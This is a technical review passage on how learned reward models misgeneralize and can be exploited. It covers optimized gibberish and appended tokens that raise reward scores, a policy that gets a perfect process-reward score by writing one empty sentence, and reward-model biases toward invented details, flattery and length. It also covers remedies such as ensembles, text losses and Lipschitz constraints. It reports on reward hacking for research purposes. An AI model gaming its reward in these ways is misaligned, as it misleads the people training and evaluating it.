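An earlier search had much less success. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, scored 30,000 random strings with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a single hump of scores that leaned slightly toward the high side. They then searched for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary output. The two studies used different reward models, text lengths and search methods, so the contrast doesn't show that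 newer reward models are easier to exploit.

### Models that score reasoning steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Developers use them to train language models in mathematics and to choose between lines of reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one from Qwen with 7 billion. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the estimate after the last step is the total score. The Qwen model looks for mistakes, and its lowest step score is the total. All scores are between 0 and 1.

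Simple edits already exposed weaknesses in the two larger models. Rewording a solution changed its score by only 0.01 or 0.02 on average, as it should. But inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Skywork score by only 0.15, compared with 0.78 for Qwen. Deleting the question lowered the Skywork score by 0.20 and the Qwen score by 0.07.

Tiwari and colleagues then used the models' gradients to search for up to 100 tokens of extra text that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. They tried the same text on eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition.

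| Process reward model | Original solutions, before | With 100 optimized tokens | New solutions, before | With the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The text that worked on the smallest model consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". It worked almost as well on the new problems, so the search had found a general weakness instead of a quirk of eight solutions.

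The larger Skywork model's score barely moved, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that size gives some protection, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that. The search may also have been too weak, as with the defense that Carlini broke. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that reward models and search engines' ranking models can look more robust than they are when an attack gets too few steps.

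A policy trained on the Qwen reward model's scores learned to exploit them, although the search for extra text had failed to do so. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME problems with a process reward model as the only source of reward. When the Qwen reward model supplied the scores, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is perfect.

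The two results are consistent because the search kept the flawed solution in place, while the policy could leave it out. In the search, one bad step kept the total low regardless of the accompanying text. Using the lowest step score limits how much added text can raise the total, but it also rewards a policy for attempting nothing.

With the smaller Skywork model as the scorer, the policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see why they scored highly, Tiwari and colleagues had the policy's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics.

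| Solutions to new problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, so 43% of the gain came from style. Accuracy hardly changed, so the other 57% may come from features that rewording doesn't change, such as more steps or more complicated algebra, rather than from better reasoning.

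The policy's accuracy was near zero throughout, so these problems may have been too hard for it. Even a reward of 1 for each correct answer might have taught it nothing, because it would almost never have received that reward. The scores clearly rose without better answers, but the same reward model might not mislead a policy that could already solve some of the problems, because that policy's correct solutions might score as well as its impressive wrong ones.

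### Errors in fluent text

A policy under ordinary training starts with fluent responses, so the first reward model errors it encounters are on fluent text. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) looked for such errors in the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, the model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. One language model proposed features that the reward model might wrongly reward, such as ending with a stock phrase. Other language models then rewrote responses with and without each feature. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored responses higher with it and a strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not prefer them. The search kept the most promising features, varied them and tested again.

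The search produced 17 final candidates from seven of the 20 topics, and ten held up on new prompts. The strangest was triple spaces between words. The search found this after a single response with a typing error led it to test misspellings, then doubled words and then extra spaces. The reward model gave lower scores for misspellings and doubled words, and higher scores for extra spaces.

A more worrying bias appeared with questions about plausible events that never happened. Adding specific invented details to an answer raised its score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. Kang, Wallace and colleagues had similarly found that a reward model overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues report persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five strong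 reward models.

These errors are small in points. An advantage of 2.52 points corresponds to a 93% chance of winning a comparison, while the gibberish scored 26 points higher than GPT-5. But a policy can gain the 2.52 points by doing more of what it already sometimes does.

The usual penalty on KL divergence can suppress a high-scoring string found by search more strongly than it suppresses invented details. Suppose training raises the share of a policy's answers about made-up events that contain invented details from 10% to 50%. The average reward rises by 0.4 × 2.52, or about 1.0, and the KL divergence is only 0.51. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling had a log-probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary chat model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Even if the string scored 26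 points above ordinary responses, the gain would be 0.26.

Some developers train without this penalty, as Zhang and colleagues did. Even then, a policy will never produce a string with a log-probability of −1,340 by chance, so training can't reinforce it. The attacker in the gibberish experiment avoided this problem because scrambling turned its ordinary sentences into gibberish from the first step. An ordinary policy would have to reach gibberish from fluent text through many intermediate stages, each scoring higher than the last, and no one has shown that such a path exists for this reward model.

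Ordinary training seems to miss most of what a deliberate attacker finds. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies on a reward model for three times as long as was best. Only about 8% of the responses met a test for successful attacks, compared with nearly all of the responses from a purpose-built attacker.

Unreadable inputs are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary policy will go wrong, but they can suggest what its errors will look like. The connecting words that wrongly raised the smaller Skywork process reward model's scores are part of the mathematical style that the policy trained on it adopted. Christian and colleagues' searches turned up bold markers, which match a preference for bold text that Wang and colleagues measured in fluent responses, though on a different reward model. The search for extra text gave no such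 hint for the Qwen process reward model because it failed to raise the score, yet the policy trained on that model reached a perfect score by writing a single empty sentence.

The biases found in fluent text may not appear in a trained policy either. Wang and colleagues note that some of the text they tested is very unlike what a policy normally writes, and triple spaces are an obvious case. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on Skywork-Reward-V2 to see which of its errors the policy would learn. The gibberish matters most for a system that searches over text directly, such as an agent that plans with a copy of the reward model's weights, because such a system doesn't need to start from fluent writing.

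## Which architectures, inputs and datasets make extrapolation worse?

Two reward networks can fit the same human judgments equally well and still disagree about unfamiliar states. Chance explains part of the disagreement, but so do the network's inputs, size, pretrained weights and method of turning features into a score. Most experiments on these choices measure how often a network ranks unfamiliar examples correctly. Fewer train a policy on the learned reward, which is a harder test.

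### A score on the screen

Michaud and colleagues, who found that a reward network had learned the wrong rule in the grid with a goal in one corner, also trained reward networks for the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. Each network saw the four latest frames, reduced to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and learned to output 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. They then blurred one region of the screen at a time and measured how much the output changed.

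The network's output depended most on the ball in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and on the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same frame in which the reward arrives, so the digits in the newest frame differ from those in the three before it. The network can detect a reward from that change without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one frame later, so the digits haven't changed when the reward arrives and the network has to detect the reward from the game itself.

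When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. They then trained policies with and without the display.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
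| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Without the display, the return of the Seaquest policy trained on the learned reward fell by 24%, compared with 47% for the policy trained on the true reward. The noisy output still contained enough information to train a policy. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so the reward network can't be the only cause of the drops. Michaud and colleagues give one return per condition, so small differences are hard to interpret.

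They recommend hiding the score in tests of reward learning, since a network that reads it hasn't learned what earns points. In driving data, a network might similarly reward braking because the dashboard brake light is on. The one-frame delay may also offer less protection when a network learns from human comparisons, because the comparison loss depends only on a clip's total reward. A score that changes one frame late would still identify the better clip almost every time.

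### Rewards that depend on actions

Suppose a robot stands one step to the right of the rack, reaching the rack earns 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving left earns 1 at once. If the robot moves right first, it reaches the rack on the third move at the earliest, which is worth 0.81. A learned reward of 0 for the "left" command and −0.19 for the "right" command explains an expert's choice here as well as the true reward does. If an engineer then reverses the motor wiring, the learned reward is still higher for "left", which now moves the robot away from the rack. A reward that depends only on whether the plate is in the rack remains correct.

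Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an adversarial method with an unrestricted reward on states and actions learns to score each action by how much worse it is than the best one in the training environment. They prove that a reward can produce the right policy under all possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. Conversely, if the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that gives the right policy in one environment gives it in all of them, provided that the first environment's transitions meet a technical condition.

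Their method, AIRL, trains a network of the form

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

to tell the expert's behavior from the policy's, and keeps only g as the reward. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the part of the explanation that depends on the environment. Fu and colleagues report near-optimal behavior from these rewards after the dynamics changed, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

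The theorem assumes that the learned reward already ranks actions correctly in every state of the training environment, so it doesn't rule out arbitrary scores on states outside the training data. In the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, new policies failed on adversarial rewards of both kinds. A state-only reward also can't represent a preference about actions, such as HalfCheetah's penalty for effort.

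### Larger reward models and more data

Later papers disagree about what the best-known experiment on reward-model size found. Zhang and colleagues, who built the gibberish attack, cite it as evidence that larger reward models and more training data worsen overoptimization, which means training on a learned score past the point where the true reward starts to fall. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites the same experiment as evidence that larger models and more data reduce overoptimization, and the original results support this reading.

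Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimized against each smaller model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, and tracked the true reward. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, set to 0 at the start, followed the curves

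- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1, when d is 2 and n is about 150. Halving β doubles the peak to 2 and moves it to d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. A lower β therefore lets an engineer optimize further before the true reward starts to fall, and reach a higher true reward.

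With policy size and data fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to off-data states. The true reward declines only if the learned score loses its connection with it as the policy moves away, as would happen if longer answers were better throughout the training data but not beyond it. Noise alone can't cause a decline if it is normally distributed and independent of the true reward, because a fixed share of every gain in the learned score is then real (80% in the earlier example of 1,000 states with small errors).

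More data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for data size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the held-out loss to 0.686, compared with 0.693 for always predicting even odds. Four passes through the same comparisons brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The choice of comparisons may matter too. McKinney and colleagues suspected that too many clips of skilled running had spoiled their HalfCheetah rewards.

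The experiment may overstate the benefit of size. The large reward model that stood in for people had the same GPT-3 architecture as the smaller ones, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. Any error that the large model shared with the smaller ones would have counted as true reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve. Smaller models also extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length, which may partly explain why larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization.

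Larger reward models still have this problem, however. The reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers has 8 billion parameters, more than the model Gao and colleagues used in place of human judges.

### The same pretraining and the same mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, the models correctly predicted 71.4% of held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. Their rankings agreed even less once reinforcement learning had moved the policy away from its starting point, especially with a weak KL penalty. Larger models did not close the gap between the score a model gave its top-ranked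 response and the scores that models from other pretraining runs gave that response.

The plate example with shared weights shows how pretraining could cause this. Versions I and II fit the same comparisons but started from different features, such as two pretraining runs might produce.

| State | Version I | Version II | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Counter | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
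| In pieces | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Cupboard | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Averaging the two versions gives the rack the highest score again. A new fine-tuning seed on version I would change the order of the data and the small starting weights of the scoring layer, but the features would stay nearly the same. Five networks differing only in this seed would all score the broken plate near 1.39, so their average would also be near 1.39.

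Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then counted how often a larger reward model scored the pick above the starting policy's summary. At the largest size tested, picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single models and least with pretraining ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size. Evaluation by a language model not trained on the preference data showed more overoptimization, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the smaller models' errors.

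Pretraining ensembles failed where all their members extrapolated in the same direction. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the assistant data were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length, but training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, since a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that is best under the biased average.

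Ensembles of reward models trained on comparisons also need a common zero point. Adding a different constant to each model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences the models predict, but it can change which model gives the lowest or median score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps scores centered near zero on inputs like the training data.

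### A scoring head or the model's own probabilities

Most language reward models have a scoring head, a final layer that multiplies the model's features by one set of weights to produce the reward. A language model can also serve as a reward model without one, through the formula

reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training),

where the probability is that of writing the given response. Direct preference optimization trains the policy as this kind of implicit reward model.

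*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models that use a scoring head with implicit reward models. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and Bradley–Terry loss. In a small test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the models with scoring heads still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward models were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed their preference for the reworded answers.

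One-word answers show part of the cause. Suppose people prefer "yes" to "no", and training adjusts only the last layer. A language model's last layer has separate weights for each word. Training raises the weights for "yes" and lowers those for "no", but it doesn't change those for "sure" and "nope", so their rewards stay equal however long training lasts. The implicit reward model behaves like the lookup table in the plate example, with an entry per word instead of per state. A scoring head uses the same weights for all answers, so if the model's features for "sure" resemble those for "yes", its score rises too. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-word answers and fixed features. In longer answers, raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others at the same position, so making one phrasing more likely can lower the reward for another that means the same.

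They then tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary datasets. The table shows how often the reward models ranked pairs correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
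| Mathematics | a different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards generalized worse than a scoring head when the same kind of content appeared in different words, but did ten points better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the second result open. A scoring head is therefore safer for changes in wording, but not for every kind of unfamiliar input.

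Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them. This is evidence against other researchers' suggestion that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to do both. The test was a puzzle that asks for a route through a network visiting every point exactly once and returning to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scoring head, but could not produce any. Removing the starting model's probability from the implicit reward formula also did not close the performance gap between the two kinds of model.

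### Preserving what pretraining learned

A scoring head has a problem of its own, because it starts from random weights. Its early gradients can distort the pretrained features before the head has learned anything useful. Yang and colleagues counter this by keeping the model's original text-generating layer and training it alongside the head:

total loss = (1 − a) × comparison loss + a × text loss.

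The simplest text loss trains the model to assign high probability to the preferred responses. The layer that outputs the reward and the layer that outputs text read the same features, so those features have to remain useful for writing text. Researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters on comparisons from a large collection, then tested it on held-out pairs and two unfamiliar datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

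| Comparisons | Method | Held-out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | with text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | with text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

On both unfamiliar datasets, the method did better with 40,000 comparisons than ordinary training did with 400,000. The gain on held-out pairs was smaller, so a developer who tested only on those would have underestimated the method's benefit. Freezing the features completely gave the worst held-out result, 63.8% with the larger dataset, because the pretrained features alone don't contain enough information about preferences.

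Yang and colleagues also optimized against these rewards, using a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In one test, reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons picked the best of up to 405 responses. With 7-billion-parameter networks, the true score rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. Under reinforcement learning, the true score began to fall early with ordinary rewards, but with the text loss it kept rising along with the learned score. The policy made only one pass through 20,000 prompts, so longer training might still have found errors in the learned reward.

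The method is derived from training a reward network against a policy that tries to exploit it. Under certain assumptions, this training objective becomes the text loss. The derivation needs an exact link between the policy and the reward, which the final design drops. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly its good experimental results, all from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

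### Outputs with a ceiling

A designer can also limit the reward directly, for example by passing the score through a sigmoid function, whose output lies between 0 and 1. This caps how much a policy can gain from a reward delusion. In the example where an overrated state scored 1.25 at every step and demonstrated states scored 1, a policy would gain nothing by leaving the demonstrated states if the reward were capped at 1.

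The ceiling helps only if good familiar states already score close to it. The sigmoid turns the rack's 0.69 into 0.67 and the broken plate's 1.39 into 0.80, so the broken plate still scores higher. The process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested gave scores between 0 and 1, and a policy still reached a perfect score with a single empty sentence. A ceiling also doesn't limit how quickly the score changes between neighboring states, as smoothness constraints are meant to do.

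Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, use a ceiling that is hard to reach by accident. Their network computes a list of features φ(s) for each state and outputs

V(s) = 1 − ‖φ(s)‖,

where ‖φ(s)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared features. The output can approach 1 only if every feature is close to 0. Suppose there are 64 features, and an unfamiliar state gives each one a random value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The length ‖φ(s)‖ is then about 4, and the output about −3. An ordinary output layer would turn the same random features into a high score about as often as a low one.

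V(s) is a value function, which estimates the future reward from a state, rather than a reward network. But Chang and colleagues add its change from one state to the next to a robot's reward, so a spuriously high value attracts the policy much as a spuriously high reward would. In their test, a simulated kitchen robot had to open a microwave. The policies did poorly when V(s) had unrestricted outputs, but solved the task consistently over five runs when it had the new form. Setting the value to 0 wherever the robot's hand was in an unlikely position also worked.

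How well this form works elsewhere should depend on how the features extrapolate. If they grow linearly, as ReLU networks' outputs do for very large inputs, V(s) keeps falling. If they drift toward a constant vector on unfamiliar inputs, the output depends on that vector's length, and a vector near zero would give unfamiliar states the highest possible score. An optimizer could also search for inputs that bring every feature to zero, although more features would mean more conditions to satisfy at once. Chang and colleagues tested only one task, with recorded rewards instead of human comparisons, so their result doesn't show which case is typical.

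### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Some newer reward models write an analysis before they judge a response. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that these generative reward models handle unfamiliar data better than models with scoring heads. Written reasoning could help a model rely on what it learned in pretraining instead of on surface features of the preference data.

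Other comparisons from 2026 are less favorable. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items with four responses each, covering diverse preferences and reworded prompts. Scoring heads had the best balance of accuracy and consistency, while generative models did much worse on writing. The best model of any kind ranked 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 49% of the time. The best scoring head ranked only 66% of pairs correctly on reasoning questions.

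The two designs can also work together. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains one model to write reasoning and another to score the response using that reasoning. The combination scored 82.8% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors and misleading style, and beat both an ordinary scoring head and a generative model on unfamiliar data. But in results collected by *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters and only a scoring head scored 82.6% on the same test, while GPT-4o as a judge scored 72.5%. These models differ in size and training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

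High benchmark accuracy also doesn't show that a reward model can withstand optimization. Zhang and colleagues attacked the same Skywork model, and it scored their optimized gibberish well above GPT-5's answers. Language models used as judges have also failed under optimization, as in the rubric experiments. A fair comparison would train scoring heads and reasoning models on the same data, optimize a policy against each, and have people judge the results.

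## Do smoothness constraints and gradient penalties help?

A smoothness constraint limits how quickly a reward network's score can change from one state to another, so the highest possible score for an unfamiliar state depends on its distance from the training data. A ceiling on the network's output, by contrast, is the same for every state.

### The Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant L of a reward network R is the largest rate at which its score can change per unit of distance between states. For any two states s and s′,

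|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

If s is an unvisited state and s′ is the nearest training state, it follows that

R(s) ≤ R(s′) + L × distance(s, s′).

Suppose the nearest training state scores 1. The table shows the highest score the unvisited state can have.

| Distance | L = 1 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 51 | 6 |

The bound is useful near the data but almost useless far from it, where the constraint still allows the linear growth that ReLU networks tend to show, as long as the slope is at most L.

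Every limit in the table is above 1, so if all the training states score 1, smoothness alone can't guarantee that a policy will prefer them to unvisited states. The bound is more useful when the data contain bad states, because it holds relative to every training state, not only the nearest. If a broken plate in the data scores −2 and L is 1, a differently broken plate at a distance of 1 can score at most −1.

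Lowering L also makes it harder to fit the training data. In the plate example, the rack has to score 1.39 above the counter. If those two states are 5 apart and L is 0.1, their scores can differ by at most 0.5, so the network predicts that people prefer the rack at most 62% of the time instead of 80%. Fitting the comparisons requires an L of at least 0.28, which allows an unvisited state 5 away from the rack to outscore it by 1.39. Rescaling the scores doesn't avoid this problem, because dividing every score by ten divides both L and the differences between good and bad states by ten.

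The bound is also useful only if its measure of distance reflects what people care about. Measuring a robot's joint angles in degrees instead of radians makes the same movement 57 times as long. In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel camera image, an attacker gained one point of reward by changing each pixel by 0.01. That change has a Euclidean length of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so a network with L = 1 still allows the one-point gain, although nobody could see the difference. In text, adding the word "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning, so an accurate reward has to change sharply over what looks like a short distance.

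### Two ways to limit the slope

Spectral normalization works on the network's weights. Write ‖W‖ for the largest factor by which a weight matrix W can stretch any vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so a ReLU network with n layers satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖.

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its norm ‖W‖, which makes the product of these norms 1. If three layers can stretch vectors by factors of 4, 3 and 2, L can be as high as 24 before normalization and at most 1 afterward. This limit holds for every input, including off-data states. The actual L may be well below 1, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. The network may then be too flat to fit its data unless the designer scales up the output.

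A gradient penalty works through the training loss. It adds the term

λ × average over sampled inputs x of (‖∇ₓR(x)‖ − k)²,

where ∇ₓR(x) is the gradient of the reward network's output with respect to its input, λ is the strength of the penalty and k is the target slope, often 1. This version also punishes slopes smaller than k. A one-sided version replaces the difference with max(0, ‖∇ₓR(x)‖ − k), which punishes only slopes that are too steep.

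The penalty constrains the slope only at the sampled inputs, and it doesn't determine whether the score rises or falls. The three small ReLU networks described earlier agree for x between 0 and 1, then continue with slopes of 1, 0 and −1. With k = 1, the two-sided penalty at x = 2 is 0 for the rising and falling networks and λ for the flat one. The one-sided penalty is 0 for all three.

### Adversarial imitation with and without the penalty

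*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) makes the strongest claim for smoothness. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator outputs the probability D that behavior came from the expert rather than the policy, and the reward is computed from D. The off-policy version reuses the policy's stored past behavior and learns action values by bootstrapping. Blondé and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks with up to ten expert demonstrations each, keeping only one of every 20 steps in each demonstration.

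With no constraint on the discriminator, the policies got almost no true return. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding noise to the labels on expert examples helped much more, but the policies still fell far short of the expert. With a penalty on the discriminator's gradient with respect to the state and action, policies reached nearly expert returns, and label noise then added little. The difference was large on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum.

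In the on-policy version, which doesn't reuse old behavior or bootstrap, policies reached top performance without the penalty. The penalty slowed learning on the running robot HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot Ant, but sped it up on three other robots, including Humanoid, the hardest task. So the benefit depends heavily on how the policy learns from the reward.

Blondé and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting. A discriminator that recognizes the expert's exact states produces a reward with narrow peaks at those states, and bootstrapping carries the peaks into the action values. Between peaks, the policy gets little guidance about where to go. A smoother reward is easier to learn from because it rises gradually from the policy's current behavior toward the expert's. This is a different benefit from preventing high scores on bad states outside the training data.

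### Where to sample the penalty

Blondé and colleagues compared three ways to choose the inputs at which to penalize the discriminator's gradient. The first picks random points on straight lines between expert examples and the policy's past behavior. The second adds random noise to the expert examples, and the third adds it to the policy's behavior. All three closed most of the gap to the expert on nearly every task, but sampling along the lines generally gave the highest and steadiest returns.

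The noise had a variance of 10 in each coordinate, while the environment kept each coordinate of the state between −5 and 5. A Humanoid input has 393 numbers, so a noisy copy typically lies about √(393 × 10) ≈ 63 units from the original. Few of these samples fall in the region between the policy and the expert. The lines between policy and expert samples become shorter as the policy improves, so the penalty concentrates in that region, whereas the noise stays the same size.

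The researchers also measured how well the discriminator met the constraint on the actions that the trained policy chose. Their measure is

exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k)²),

where ∇D is the gradient of D with respect to the state and action. With k = 1, it equals 1 for gradients no longer than 1, 0.37 for a gradient of length 2 and 0.02 for a gradient of length 3. It stayed close to 1 when they sampled along the lines, between 0.1 and 0.7 when they used noise, and near 0 without a penalty. It also rose with the strength of the penalty, and the settings that met the constraint more often produced better policies.

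These measurements cover only states that the policy visited. A new policy trained on the frozen reward starts in states that the original policy may no longer visit, so the penalty would have to cover those states too. The results with noise suggest that sampling more widely weakens the constraint along the original policy's path.

A limit on the slope of D also doesn't directly limit the slope of the reward. The study's main reward was −log(1 − D), whose gradient with respect to the state and action is

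∇D / (1 − D).

If the gradient of D has length 1, the reward's gradient has length 2 at D = 0.5 and 100 at D = 0.99. Blondé and colleagues argue that D rarely gets that high for the policy's behavior during training, because successful imitation brings it toward 0.5. But a reward delusion here is a region that the discriminator confidently misclassifies as expert behavior, and the constraint on the reward is weakest there.

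### How variations compound

A small change in the robot's state affects later rewards as well as the next one. Suppose that, under a fixed policy, a change in the current state changes the next state by at most c times as much, and that the reward changes by at most δ per unit of change in the state. The reward k steps later then changes by at most cᵏδ per unit of the original change. With discount factor γ, the slope of the total future reward is at most

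δ × (1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = δ / (1 − γc), if γc < 1.

With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 9δ when c is 0.9 and 100δ when c is 1. When c is 1.02, the infinite sum has no limit, and the bound over 1,000 steps is about 1.75 million × δ. Blondé and colleagues call this effect compounding variations. For example, when a robot is about to lose its balance, a small push can determine whether it falls.

Their theorem gives a bound that is too small. It limits the slope of the action values to δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C plays the role of c². Suppose the reward is δ times the state and the state never changes. The future reward then has a slope of 100δ, but the theorem allows only 7.1δ. The proof adds the squares of the gradients' lengths, but the triangle inequality requires adding the lengths. The qualitative conclusion still holds after this correction. Limiting the reward's slope helps limit the slope of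 the action values, but only if the environment and the policy don't amplify small changes too much.

Smoothing the action values directly did not remove the need for the penalty on the discriminator. Training already added small random changes to the actions used in the bootstrapping targets, which discourages action values that change sharply with the action, but the policies still failed without the penalty.

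### A larger study with a different answer

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and reached a more modest conclusion. They randomly varied more than 50 design choices on ten robot tasks, which let them compare regularizers (methods that limit overfitting) under many combinations of other settings.

Spectral normalization of the discriminator worked best overall. Penalizing the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input did slightly worse, on par with weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen inputs and hidden units during training. Neither weight decay nor dropout uses distances between states. The best settings were strong, however, with dropout removing half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units.

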